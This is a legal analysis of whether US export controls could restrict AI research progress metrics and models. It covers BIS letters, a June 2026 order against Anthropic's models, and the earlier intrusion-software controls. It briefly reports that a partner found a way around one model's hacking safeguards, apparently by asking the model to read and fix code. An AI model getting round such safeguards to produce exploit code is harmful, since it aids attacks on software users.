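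If the series were only EAR99, the company could normally share it with its foreign staff without a license. The Entity List could still cause problems if a staff member also works for a listed organization. BIS gives the example of an Indian researcher on sabbatical from such an organization. Because he still works there, BIS treats any technology he receives, even EAR99 technology, as a transfer to his employer. Someone who has left a listed organization does not create the same problem.

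### Outside evaluators

Evaluators often see information that a company will not publish. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish all the relevant information, partly because details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

METR is an American nonprofit, so Anthropic would not export the series by showing it to US citizens and permanent residents on METR's staff in California. If a team member were a British citizen on a work visa, Anthropic would need a license before showing it to her. If an American member later described it to a British colleague at METR's office, METR would need the license.

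Anthropic could not solve this problem by redacting METR's reports, which it has the right to do, because a release to a foreign evaluator happens when she reads the original. Redactions only limit what the public sees.

The team's six members use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools (Сизов 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). If an American evaluator flew to London with the series on her laptop, that would be an export unless the file was properly encrypted. If she left the laptop at home but recited the figures to a British colleague in London, that would be a release. BIS proposed a separate provision for Americans who go abroad and use knowledge they acquired at home, but dropped it in 2016 because the rules on inspections and on oral and written exchanges already covered such cases.

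In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the invented control, OpenAI would have to know where each assessor's staff worked and which of them were foreign persons. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, so OpenAI could avoid the licensing problem by leaving the series out of that scope, but the assessors would then know less about how fast OpenAI's research was moving.

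An evaluator might also produce a listed metric itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR calculated an efficiency series in Berkeley, the series would be in the United States and so could be subject to the EAR. METR might then need a license to discuss it with its foreign staff, unless the series qualified as fundamental research.

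If the metric were EAR99, these arrangements could mostly continue without licenses.

### Foreign regulators and safety institutes

Foreign governments, including friendly ones, also count as foreign persons. A company would need a license to share the listed series with a British safety institute, even if it shared the series with the institute's officials in San Francisco.

The European Union's AI Act could require a company to disclose information that US export controls may restrict. Developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, computing power and evaluation results, and must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also ask for other information it needs to check compliance. The Act does not specifically require a speedup multiplier or an efficiency series, but documentation on training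 methods could include much of what is in the attribution table.

If BIS had listed that information, sending it from San Francisco to Brussels would be an export to Belgium. The Commission could fine the company for withholding it, while BIS could penalize the company for sending it without a license. Under the EAR, following US export rules does not excuse anyone from following foreign law, or vice versa. To comply with both, the company would need a license quickly, or an exception that BIS had written for regulators.

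A license for the first transfer might not cover later ones. If the Commission forwarded the series to a French regulator, that would be a reexport from Belgium to France. Showing it to foreign staff in Brussels could be a deemed reexport, but BIS makes several allowances for authorized recipients. For example, these recipients can generally share technology with permanent employees who are citizens only of certain close US allies, provided the release happens in one of those countries or in the United States. Employees from other countries may qualify under further conditions, such as holding a security clearance from the host government.

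Foreign institutes can also make their own measurements. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and had given third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model. A figure British officials calculated in London from their own tests would probably not be American technology.

The answer could change if the institute combined its own measurements with a listed American series. BIS can control foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology if the American part is worth more than 25% of the total (10% for a few embargoed destinations). To rely on the exemption for smaller shares, the institute would first have to file a one-time report with BIS. It would also need to estimate a fair market price for the series, which is hard because the series is secret and nobody sells it.

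An EAR99 series would cause few of these problems. A company could normally send it to Brussels or London without a license, and the series would not count as controlled American content when the institute sent its report to most countries.

### Overseas investors

An investor in Singapore might ask for the efficiency series before buying shares. Emailing it would be an export to Singapore, even under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would help keep the series unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR.

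Companies often give investors documents through a password-protected website. Posting the series on an American server would not release it to an investor who never opened it. However, if the company knows that sharing a password will result in an unlicensed release, it needs the same permission to share the password as to share the technology. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the company would need that permission if it was aware that the investor would very probably open the file.

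If the Singaporean fund sent an American employee to a meeting in San Francisco, telling her the figures would not be a deemed export to her. BIS might still treat it as a release to the fund, which is a foreign person. The company could also be liable if it knew she would send the figures to Singapore without a license.

If the series were EAR99, the company could usually give it to the Singaporean fund without a license.

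### Foreign parents and cloud partners

Common ownership does not remove the need for a license. If a Japanese company owned an AI laboratory in California, the laboratory would export the series by sending it to Tokyo. The same problem could arise with Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, because its parent company is Irish. Anthropic could share the series with US citizens at Accenture's American subsidiary, but they would need a license to forward it to Dublin.

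BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is encrypted end to end to a sufficient standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data must be encrypted before it crosses a border, and no third party, including a cloud provider, can have the means to decrypt it. A company could therefore keep an encrypted copy of the series on a server in Ireland without a license.

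If the series is classified as EAR99, neither the transfer to Tokyo nor the unencrypted copy in Ireland would normally need a license. Encryption would still be sensible for commercial reasons.

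## Controls imposed by letter, and the Anthropic order of June 2026

Two BIS powers don't depend on an entry on the control list. BIS can sometimes require a license for an efficiency series by writing the company a letter, even if the series is only EAR99. It can also restrict some of what Americans do for foreign military intelligence, even if they export nothing.

### Is-informed letters

Several sections of Part 744 of the EAR let BIS inform a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Lawyers call these notices "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters, but it often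 follows them with public restrictions.

The letter to Anthropic relied on § 744.22, which concerns military intelligence. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency can require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with a military-intelligence organization in certain countries. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The organizations are the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS reviews any license application with a presumption of denial.

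BIS can write such a letter about an EAR99 item, so it could require a license for the attribution table even though no list entry covers it. But the information must still be an item, and a letter doesn't change what counts as technology, so BIS cannot use § 744.22 to restrict a figure that doesn't meet the definition.

The list of countries limits BIS less than it seems to, because BIS can act on a risk of diversion. If BIS suspected that a trading company in Singapore would pass technology to the GRU, it could require a license for exports to that company.

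### Interim controls on emerging technology

Congress included a second letter power in ECRA. The U.S. Code section *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* directs the President to lead a regular process in which several agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce must then control those technologies. The section lets it start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

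This power does not require an existing list entry either, but Commerce can use it only for "technology", and only for technology that the agencies have identified. The identification process must include a period for public comment, and the agencies must consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether they would stop it from spreading abroad. A company's newest model probably could not have gone through this process before a confidential letter arrived. The government's best argument is that BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but it asked about broad fields such as deep learning.

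The speedup multiplier does not meet the legal definition of "technology," even though people often call AI an "emerging technology." A regulator might argue that facts about AI progress belong to that technology, but that would confuse the everyday meaning of the word with the legal one.

### "Support" for military intelligence

The third power restricts what people do, so it can apply even when no item is involved. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars US persons from providing "support" for certain activities, including foreign work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS added foreign military intelligence to these activities in January 2021 to implement ECRA.

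Three of the four kinds of support involve moving items between or within foreign countries, or helping someone else do so. The fourth is "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of the restricted activities or organizations. That wording doesn't mention items, so support can include handing over information that is not technology.

Suppose an American who used to work at an AI company consults for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and gives it only speedup multipliers and her opinion of how reliable they are. She would need a license even though she exported no technology, because she would be performing a service for a military-intelligence organization. BIS would review her license application with a presumption of denial.

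It is less clear whether mentioning a figure once, without payment, is a "service". BIS's examples are mostly commercial, such as selling, financing and negotiating. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed to clarify the definition of support and to extend the rules to more foreign military and intelligence bodies, after Congress had widened BIS's authority to cover "military, security, or intelligence services". The August 2026 text of the rules still has the older definition and covers only military intelligence.

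Using only published information may not protect the consultant. BIS wrote an exclusion for published information into the part of this section that covers chipmaking, but specified that the exclusion does not limit the general ban on support. A paid briefing based entirely on newspaper articles could therefore need a license. Posting a figure on a public website is different, because the company is not performing a service for the GRU merely because a GRU officer can read the page, any more than an American newspaper is.

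BIS can also send letters under this section if an activity "could involve" support. Its officials can give the notice orally, as long as they confirm it in writing within two working days. But the activity must be connected to one of the restricted organizations or uses, so a company could still tell a British investor its speedup multiplier if it had no reason to think the investor worked with one of them.

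### The June 12 letter

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, 2026. It had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for testing advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These details come from Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter and whose report News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick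 cited § 744.22(b) and the interim-control power in ECRA.

The order covered a French customer in Paris, a French tourist in New York and Anthropic's French employees in San Francisco. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

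Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Spencer Fane identifies the partner as Amazon, whose researchers used the method to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them.

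Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) responded that the company had seen only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the method, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

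### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether Commerce had gone through the process for identifying emerging technology and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

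Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company had employees in Canada and said in its complaint that access to Fable was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the powers Congress granted in ECRA.

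Commerce relaxed the order three days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated June 26, in which Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained restricted.

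Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Commerce reserved the right to consider a new license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for such a decision and gave no right to a hearing or appeal.

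Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the June 12 letter was lawful.

BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. He said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. His argument may be enough to defend a letter under § 744.22, but it does not show that Commerce could use its interim powers, which apply only to technology that several agencies have already identified together.

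### Whether a model is technology

The government's case is strongest for the model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and BIS had already treated weights as technology in its 2025 control. If weights are technology, BIS could use § 744.22 to restrict them without a list entry. It could also argue that stolen weights would give the thief a powerful hacking tool, which makes it easy to believe that foreign military intelligence is interested in them.

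Lutnick's order, however, restricted the "models", not only their weights. Mayer Brown considers this the first time that Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded the 2025 control, but entry 4E091 was still legally in effect in June. Commerce could have tried to use it to control the weights, but the result would have been much less restrictive, because the entry did not restrict remote use or Anthropic's permanent foreign staff.

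### Whether using a model releases it

To justify cutting off foreign customers, the government has to show that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using remotely hosted software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. If BIS already had this power, there would be little need for the bill. The bill is reasonable evidence that BIS lacks the power, but not proof, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

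The government's best reply is that a customer who never sees a model's weights could still copy some of its abilities by "distillation", which means asking the model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. It may be hard to tell such a customer from an ordinary one. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

Harvard Law Review replies with its comparison to object code and BIS's position that potential access is not a release. The reply is convincing when applied to most customers, because someone who asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract learns nothing about how to build it. The distillation argument could support restricting customers who send millions of suspicious questions, but it is a poor basis for stopping everyone else.

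The order's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with § 744.22. BIS could argue that the risk of diversion is global because a user in any country might pass on what the model produces. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but considers a license requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. Section 744.22 also refers to "specific exports", and it is hard to see what that phrase would exclude if it covered all use of a product by all foreigners.

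### Whether a model's answers are technology

Rozenshtein suggested a different argument, which doesn't depend on whether a customer receives the model. A model's answer might itself be "information necessary" for developing an item, and therefore technology. Suppose a user in Berlin persuades Fable 5 to explain how to build a particular hacking tool. If the explanation is necessary for developing the tool, Anthropic has sent technology to Germany, even though the model never left Anthropic's servers. Entry 4E001 covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", so the explanation might be on the control list.

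Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning individual answers or identifying any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop. Most of the answers did not yet exist when he wrote it. Rozenshtein also saw the theory's limits. He said the government would have to justify a total ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

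The theory is sound for answers that contain technology, but it does not make a translation or a recipe technology. It therefore supports a ban on all foreign use only if the government can also restrict harmless answers in order to stop the dangerous ones, and nothing in the definition gives the government that power.

Under this theory, the ordinary test for technology still applies to progress metrics. A model's answer to a foreign user could be technology if it included the learning-rate values from the attribution table. But the answer "AI makes our research 1.8 times as fast" would be no more necessary for developing anything than the same sentence from an employee.

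### What a court could review

A company that receives a letter has fewer legal options than most regulated businesses. Americans usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required procedures. Congress exempted the government's work under ECRA from that act's rules on judicial review and on notice and comment (50 U.S.C. 4821). A company therefore cannot use the act to argue that BIS misjudged the evidence.

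It can still bring constitutional claims and argue that BIS clearly exceeded the power Congress gave it. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Legion's argument about ECRA was of this kind, so it might have failed even if the judge had thought Commerce's reading of the rules was poor.

A constitutional claim did succeed in Anthropic's other dispute with the government. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the introduction to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*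 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

That case shows that a court may examine the government's reasons even when officials invoke national security, though it concerned different laws and did not decide what BIS can do under ECRA. A company that received an export letter after criticizing the administration could make a similar argument about retaliation.

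### A letter about the speedup multiplier

Suppose BIS sent an AI company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, requiring a license before the company told any foreign person that "AI makes our research 1.8 times as fast". The letter's strengths and weaknesses would be almost the opposite of those of the Anthropic letter.

| Legal question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
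| Is it technology? | The weights probably are; the running model is disputed | No |
| Does a foreign recipient receive it? | Customers receive only answers | Yes, anyone who hears the number has all of it |
| Might foreign military intelligence want it? | Yes, for hacking | Yes, to judge how fast American AI is advancing |
| Can the company end the control by publishing? | Only by giving away the weights | It could publish the number, but was never bound |

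The risk of diversion might be easier to show for the multiplier, because studying a rival country's progress is ordinary intelligence work. But § 744.22 applies only to items, and the multiplier is not one. The interim powers would not help BIS, because they also require technology.

BIS could lawfully send a much narrower letter. If a US company had a contract to supply progress metrics to a foreign laboratory, and BIS had evidence that the laboratory worked for Chinese military intelligence, BIS could require a license under the rules on support. The company would have to stop supplying the multiplier to that laboratory, but could still give the figure to its own foreign staff and to investors in London.

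BIS would have a stronger basis for a letter about the attribution table, because the table does contain technology. It would still need to show a risk that the table would reach military intelligence, which it could do more easily for one suspicious recipient than for every foreigner.

Treasury's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are a possible alternative. IEEPA can cover services as well as goods, and Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, Harvard Law Review notes that IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials". A written report containing the multiplier would be a natural example, so IEEPA looks like an even weaker basis than the EAR for an order about this figure.

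### Why a company might obey anyway

The June order shows that these limits may matter little on the day a letter arrives. Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasons but complied within hours, even though this meant taking two models away from all their users. Keeping a multiplier from foreign staff would be far less disruptive. Willful violations of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would take that risk to share such a number.

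BIS would also be more likely to restrict a category of information than a single sentence. A letter restricting "data on the acceleration of AI research", for example, would cover both the attribution table and the multiplier. The company's lawyers could conclude that the letter was valid only for the table and still advise the company to withhold everything until BIS clarified the letter. Anthropic similarly went beyond the scope of the order when it cut off American users because it could not separate them from foreign ones.

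An order about metrics could go unchallenged for longer. Legion knew about the June order because its software stopped working. If a company stopped giving foreign evaluators its efficiency figures, the evaluators might assume it was protecting commercial secrets. Even if they suspected that the government had sent the company a letter, they would have to persuade a court that a letter they had never seen had harmed them.

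The government may not need a letter to get companies to comply. On the day that Commerce partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. If an official asked a company to keep its progress metrics confidential, the company would probably take the request seriously, even if the official had no legal power to enforce it.

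There is no public sign that this has happened. After the June order, OpenAI published its detailed figures and Anthropic let METR publish its multiplier. BIS would also struggle to suppress such a figure by writing to one company. METR calculated the multiplier itself, so a letter addressed only to Anthropic would not have stopped METR's staff from discussing it with foreign colleagues.

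## What a rule written to cover progress metrics would need

A letter binds only the company that receives it, so controlling progress metrics across the industry would require a rule. The rule would have to name the information, connect it to an item, set a threshold and stop companies from avoiding the control by publishing. BIS could write most of this itself, but covering the speedup multiplier would arguably require an act of Congress.

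### What BIS could write and what Congress would have to

Most technology entries cover only information "required" for something else on the control list, so they exclude nearly all metrics. BIS can avoid this limit by listing the information itself. Its 2025 entry for model weights did this, and a new entry could name "measurements of the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score".

The listed information would still have to be technology, because the control list is a list of items. BIS can rewrite its own definition of technology, as it did in 2016, but it can't rewrite the one in ECRA. According to Mayer Brown, the statute defines technology to "include" such necessary information. BIS could argue that "include" only introduces an example and that other information can be technology too. But if information could be technology without being necessary for anything, Congress had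 no reason to mention necessity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its powers in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which postponed the return of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027. BIS cited its authority over exports of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction" and its authority to take any other lawful action necessary to carry out ECRA. The second power is broadly worded, but BIS can use it only to carry out ECRA, which is mostly about items.

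A rule would also have to say which item the metric concerns. For the efficiency series, BIS could specify AI models above a certain size and state that a model's code and weights together form an item. The item doesn't need its own entry, since BIS already controls technology for developing "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools, without listing the intrusion software itself. The speedup multiplier is harder to cover because it describes an organization rather than an item.

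BIS could reuse the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from its 2025 control. A threshold based on the metric's own value would work badly. If a license requirement began at a speedup of 1.5, and a company announced speedups of 1.2, 1.3 and then 1.4 before it stopped making announcements, its rivals could guess that it had passed 1.5.

Finally, BIS would have to add a third exception to the exclusion for published information, alongside those for encryption software and certain gun files. Without one, a company could free a metric from the control by posting it on its website. BIS would also need a similar exception to the exclusion for fundamental research. Otherwise, an evaluator that intended to publish a metric could share it abroad before publication.

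| Part of the rule | Could BIS adopt it without Congress? |
|---|---|
| Entry for information that is already technology | Yes |
| Entry for information that no item depends on | Doubtful |
| Statement that a large AI model is an item | Probably |
| Threshold based on training operations | Yes |
| Exception for published metrics | Yes, but courts might strike it down under the First Amendment |

BIS could also act quickly, because ECRA lets it issue final rules without first asking for public comments. A company would struggle to challenge the rule directly, since ECRA limits judicial review. But if the government prosecuted someone for sharing a multiplier, the defendant could argue that the figure was not "technology".

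Congress could remove that doubt by authorizing controls on AI research data whether or not the data are technology. The Remote Access Security Act would address a different gap in a similar way, by giving BIS power over remote access instead of stretching the meaning of "export". The older Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data concerning" the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the special nuclear material they use, whether or not anyone needs the data to build something. A similar statute on AI metrics would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

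### Temporary entries and the 2018 notice

BIS can control items more quickly, before it has settled on a permanent entry, through the "0Y521" series it created in April 2012. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* explains that 0 stands for the miscellaneous category and Y is a placeholder for the type of item. Temporary entries for software are therefore numbered 0D521, and those for technology 0E521.

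The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an entry. They must find that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. Exporters then need a license for every country except Canada. The only other exception is for exports by or to US government agencies.

The entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. BIS can extend it further only if the head of BIS decides that doing so is in the national security or foreign policy interest of the United States. If the entry expires before BIS moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

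BIS used this procedure for AI once, after first considering a much broader range of technologies. In November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, it published a notice asking the public how to identify emerging technologies that were essential to national security. The notice listed 14 broad categories as examples, including AI and machine learning, with subcategories such as deep learning, computer vision and speech processing. It imposed no license requirements, and BIS wrote that it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to things outside the EAR, such as fundamental research.

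The control that followed for AI covered a single kind of program. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the agency restricted software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite-style images and in point clouds, which are sets of points that map a surface. The software had to do all of the following:

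- let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation
- train a particular type of neural network on them
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

The entry would not have covered a program that did everything except adjust for color. The control also did not extend to technology, so a company needed no license under this entry to export a measurement of how well the software worked.

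BIS extended the control to its three-year limit because of the pandemic, according to the agency's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The United States had proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the group did not formally meet in 2020, and its discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter. The software still appears in BIS's table of temporary entries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, but that does not mean the control is still active. The table also still includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-ray imaging, with an expiry date in 2016.

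Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a 0Y521 entry to set common thresholds for AI models after the Anthropic order. BIS could do the same for training methods under 0E521. A one-year control would suit progress metrics fairly well because they lose their value quickly. But the procedure only speeds up listing and doesn't make a multiplier count as "technology".

An extension would also be awkward. The United States would have to propose to the Wassenaar Arrangement that its members control figures about the speed of AI research. The group works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block the proposal. BIS could still keep the entry for three years, because an extension requires only that it submit the proposal. During that time, American companies would face a restriction that their foreign competitors did not.

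### When a control covered security research

BIS has already tried to control a kind of research information, and its first attempt went badly. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for creating and operating intrusion software, as well as technology for developing such software. Intrusion software evades a device's monitoring or defenses and then takes or changes data, or makes a program run an outsider's instructions. Governments had been buying the tools to spy on people.

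The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to put this into American law in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explained that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would also have denied licenses by default for products that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

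The proposal caused trouble because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and writes a program to show that it can be exploited. She wants to email the details and the program to the manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw before criminals find it. Under the proposal, she might have needed a license to send that email. She could have avoided the requirement by publishing everything, but that would have given criminals the same information.

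The proposal limited the new technology paragraph to what was "required" for developing intrusion software, but this narrowed the paragraph very little. Know-how for getting past a device's defenses is what makes intrusion software work, so it would easily qualify as "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function.

BIS asked in the proposal whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries described the wrong things, that ordinary security work would need too many licenses, and that the technology control could cripple research. Privacy International warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research. The group was itself a critic of the spyware industry, so its warning is good evidence that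 the complaints reflected problems in the drafting and not just companies' dislike of regulation.

The United States took the proposal's problems back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 and negotiated three main changes. *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021) describes them. The hardware and software entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which fits malicious tools better. Basic software updates are exempt. The technology entry excludes information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

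These exclusions depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them. Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items* (2021) lists some of BIS's examples of such people, including network administrators, emergency response teams and software developers. The researcher in Texas could therefore email details of the flaw to the German manufacturer without a license, but would need one to send them to a broker who buys flaws to resell to spies.

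BIS added a license exception that permits exports of the controlled items to most countries. The exception has tighter limits for recipients in countries such as China and Russia, and nobody may use it if they know the recipient will break into a system without permission. BIS expected the whole rule to produce only 170 new license applications a year. The controls took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

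Some commenters still considered the exclusions too narrow. The incident response exclusion covers only "necessary" information, and one commenter wanted it to cover information that is not strictly necessary, as well as information needed to prevent incidents. Another pointed out that researchers also share information about flaws for reasons other than fixing a specific one. In its final rule of May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to widen the exclusions because it thought much of this information was already not controlled. Its examples included attackers' tactics and which products contain vulnerabilities.

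That last example is the most useful part of the episode for progress metrics, because even in its entry on hacking know-how, BIS distinguishes the fact that a product has a flaw from the technical details of exploiting it. Knowing that the flaw exists can be very valuable to an attacker, who then knows where to look. Similarly, a rival can learn from the efficiency series that better training methods exist, but not what they are.

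A rule on metrics would also need its own version of the disclosure exclusion. Outside evaluators such as METR do for AI companies roughly what incident response teams do for networks, and they often work across borders and before publication. BIS could exempt information exchanged with people responsible for evaluating or regulating a model. It should not limit the exemption to "necessary" information, because evaluators can't know which figures they need until they have seen them.

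### A narrow draft and a broad draft

The following drafts are illustrations, not proposals that anyone has made. The narrow one covers methods:

> This entry covers technology for developing AI models, consisting of settings, data proportions or procedures that (a) a competent developer could apply directly, (b) a developer has used to train a model with 10²⁶ or more operations, and (c) cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score by at least 10% compared with the best published alternative. It covers test results only if they reveal such settings, proportions or procedures.

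The broad one covers information about research:

> Information in any form, published or not, about the speed, cost, automation or efficiency of AI research at an organization that has trained a model with 10²⁶ or more operations.

Suppose the company behind the five sample disclosures has trained a model of that size, and no published method is as efficient as its October methods.

| | Sample disclosure | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
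|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speedup multiplier | Not covered | Covered (speed) |
| 2 | Success-rate table | Not covered | Covered (automation) |
| 3 | Spending per researcher | Not covered | Covered (cost) |
| 4 | Efficiency series | Not covered | Covered (efficiency) |
| 5 | Attribution table | Data proportions and learning-rate values covered | Factors of 1.25 and 1.6 covered; the values themselves arguably not |

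Under the narrow draft, the company has to check how much computing power each improvement saves. If the best published alternatives are no better than its January methods, the new data mix cuts the computing power needed by 20% (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), and the new schedule cuts it by 37.5% (1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625). Both exceed the 10% threshold, so the company needs a license to send the data proportions or the learning-rate values abroad. It could still delete those settings and send the two factors, 1.25 and 1.6, without a license, because the factors don't reveal the settings.

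The narrow draft is therefore an ordinary technology control that uses a progress metric only as a yardstick, as the existing entry for lithography technology does. BIS could adopt it by rule, and would not need an exception for published information, because companies already have good reasons to keep their best methods secret. It might be a sensible control on know-how, but it would do nothing to stop a foreign government from learning how fast American AI research is moving.

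The broad draft would stop some of that, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary business. The company would need a license to send its research budget to a bank in London, or to tell a job applicant in Paris how many of its experiments are now run by AI. Public companies in the United States have to report their research spending to investors, and because the draft applies to published information, a public AI company would need an export license before filing its annual report.

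The draft would also cover information from outsiders, because it does not say who must have produced it. It would cover METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, a newspaper article about that estimate, and a blogger's guess based on job advertisements.

A listing can also affect investment. Hogan Lovells notes that BIS's cybersecurity items count as "critical technologies" in US reviews of foreign investment, so some investments in companies that develop them may require a government filing. If BIS listed progress metrics for the same reasons, a company that calculated the pace of its own research might count as a developer of critical technology.

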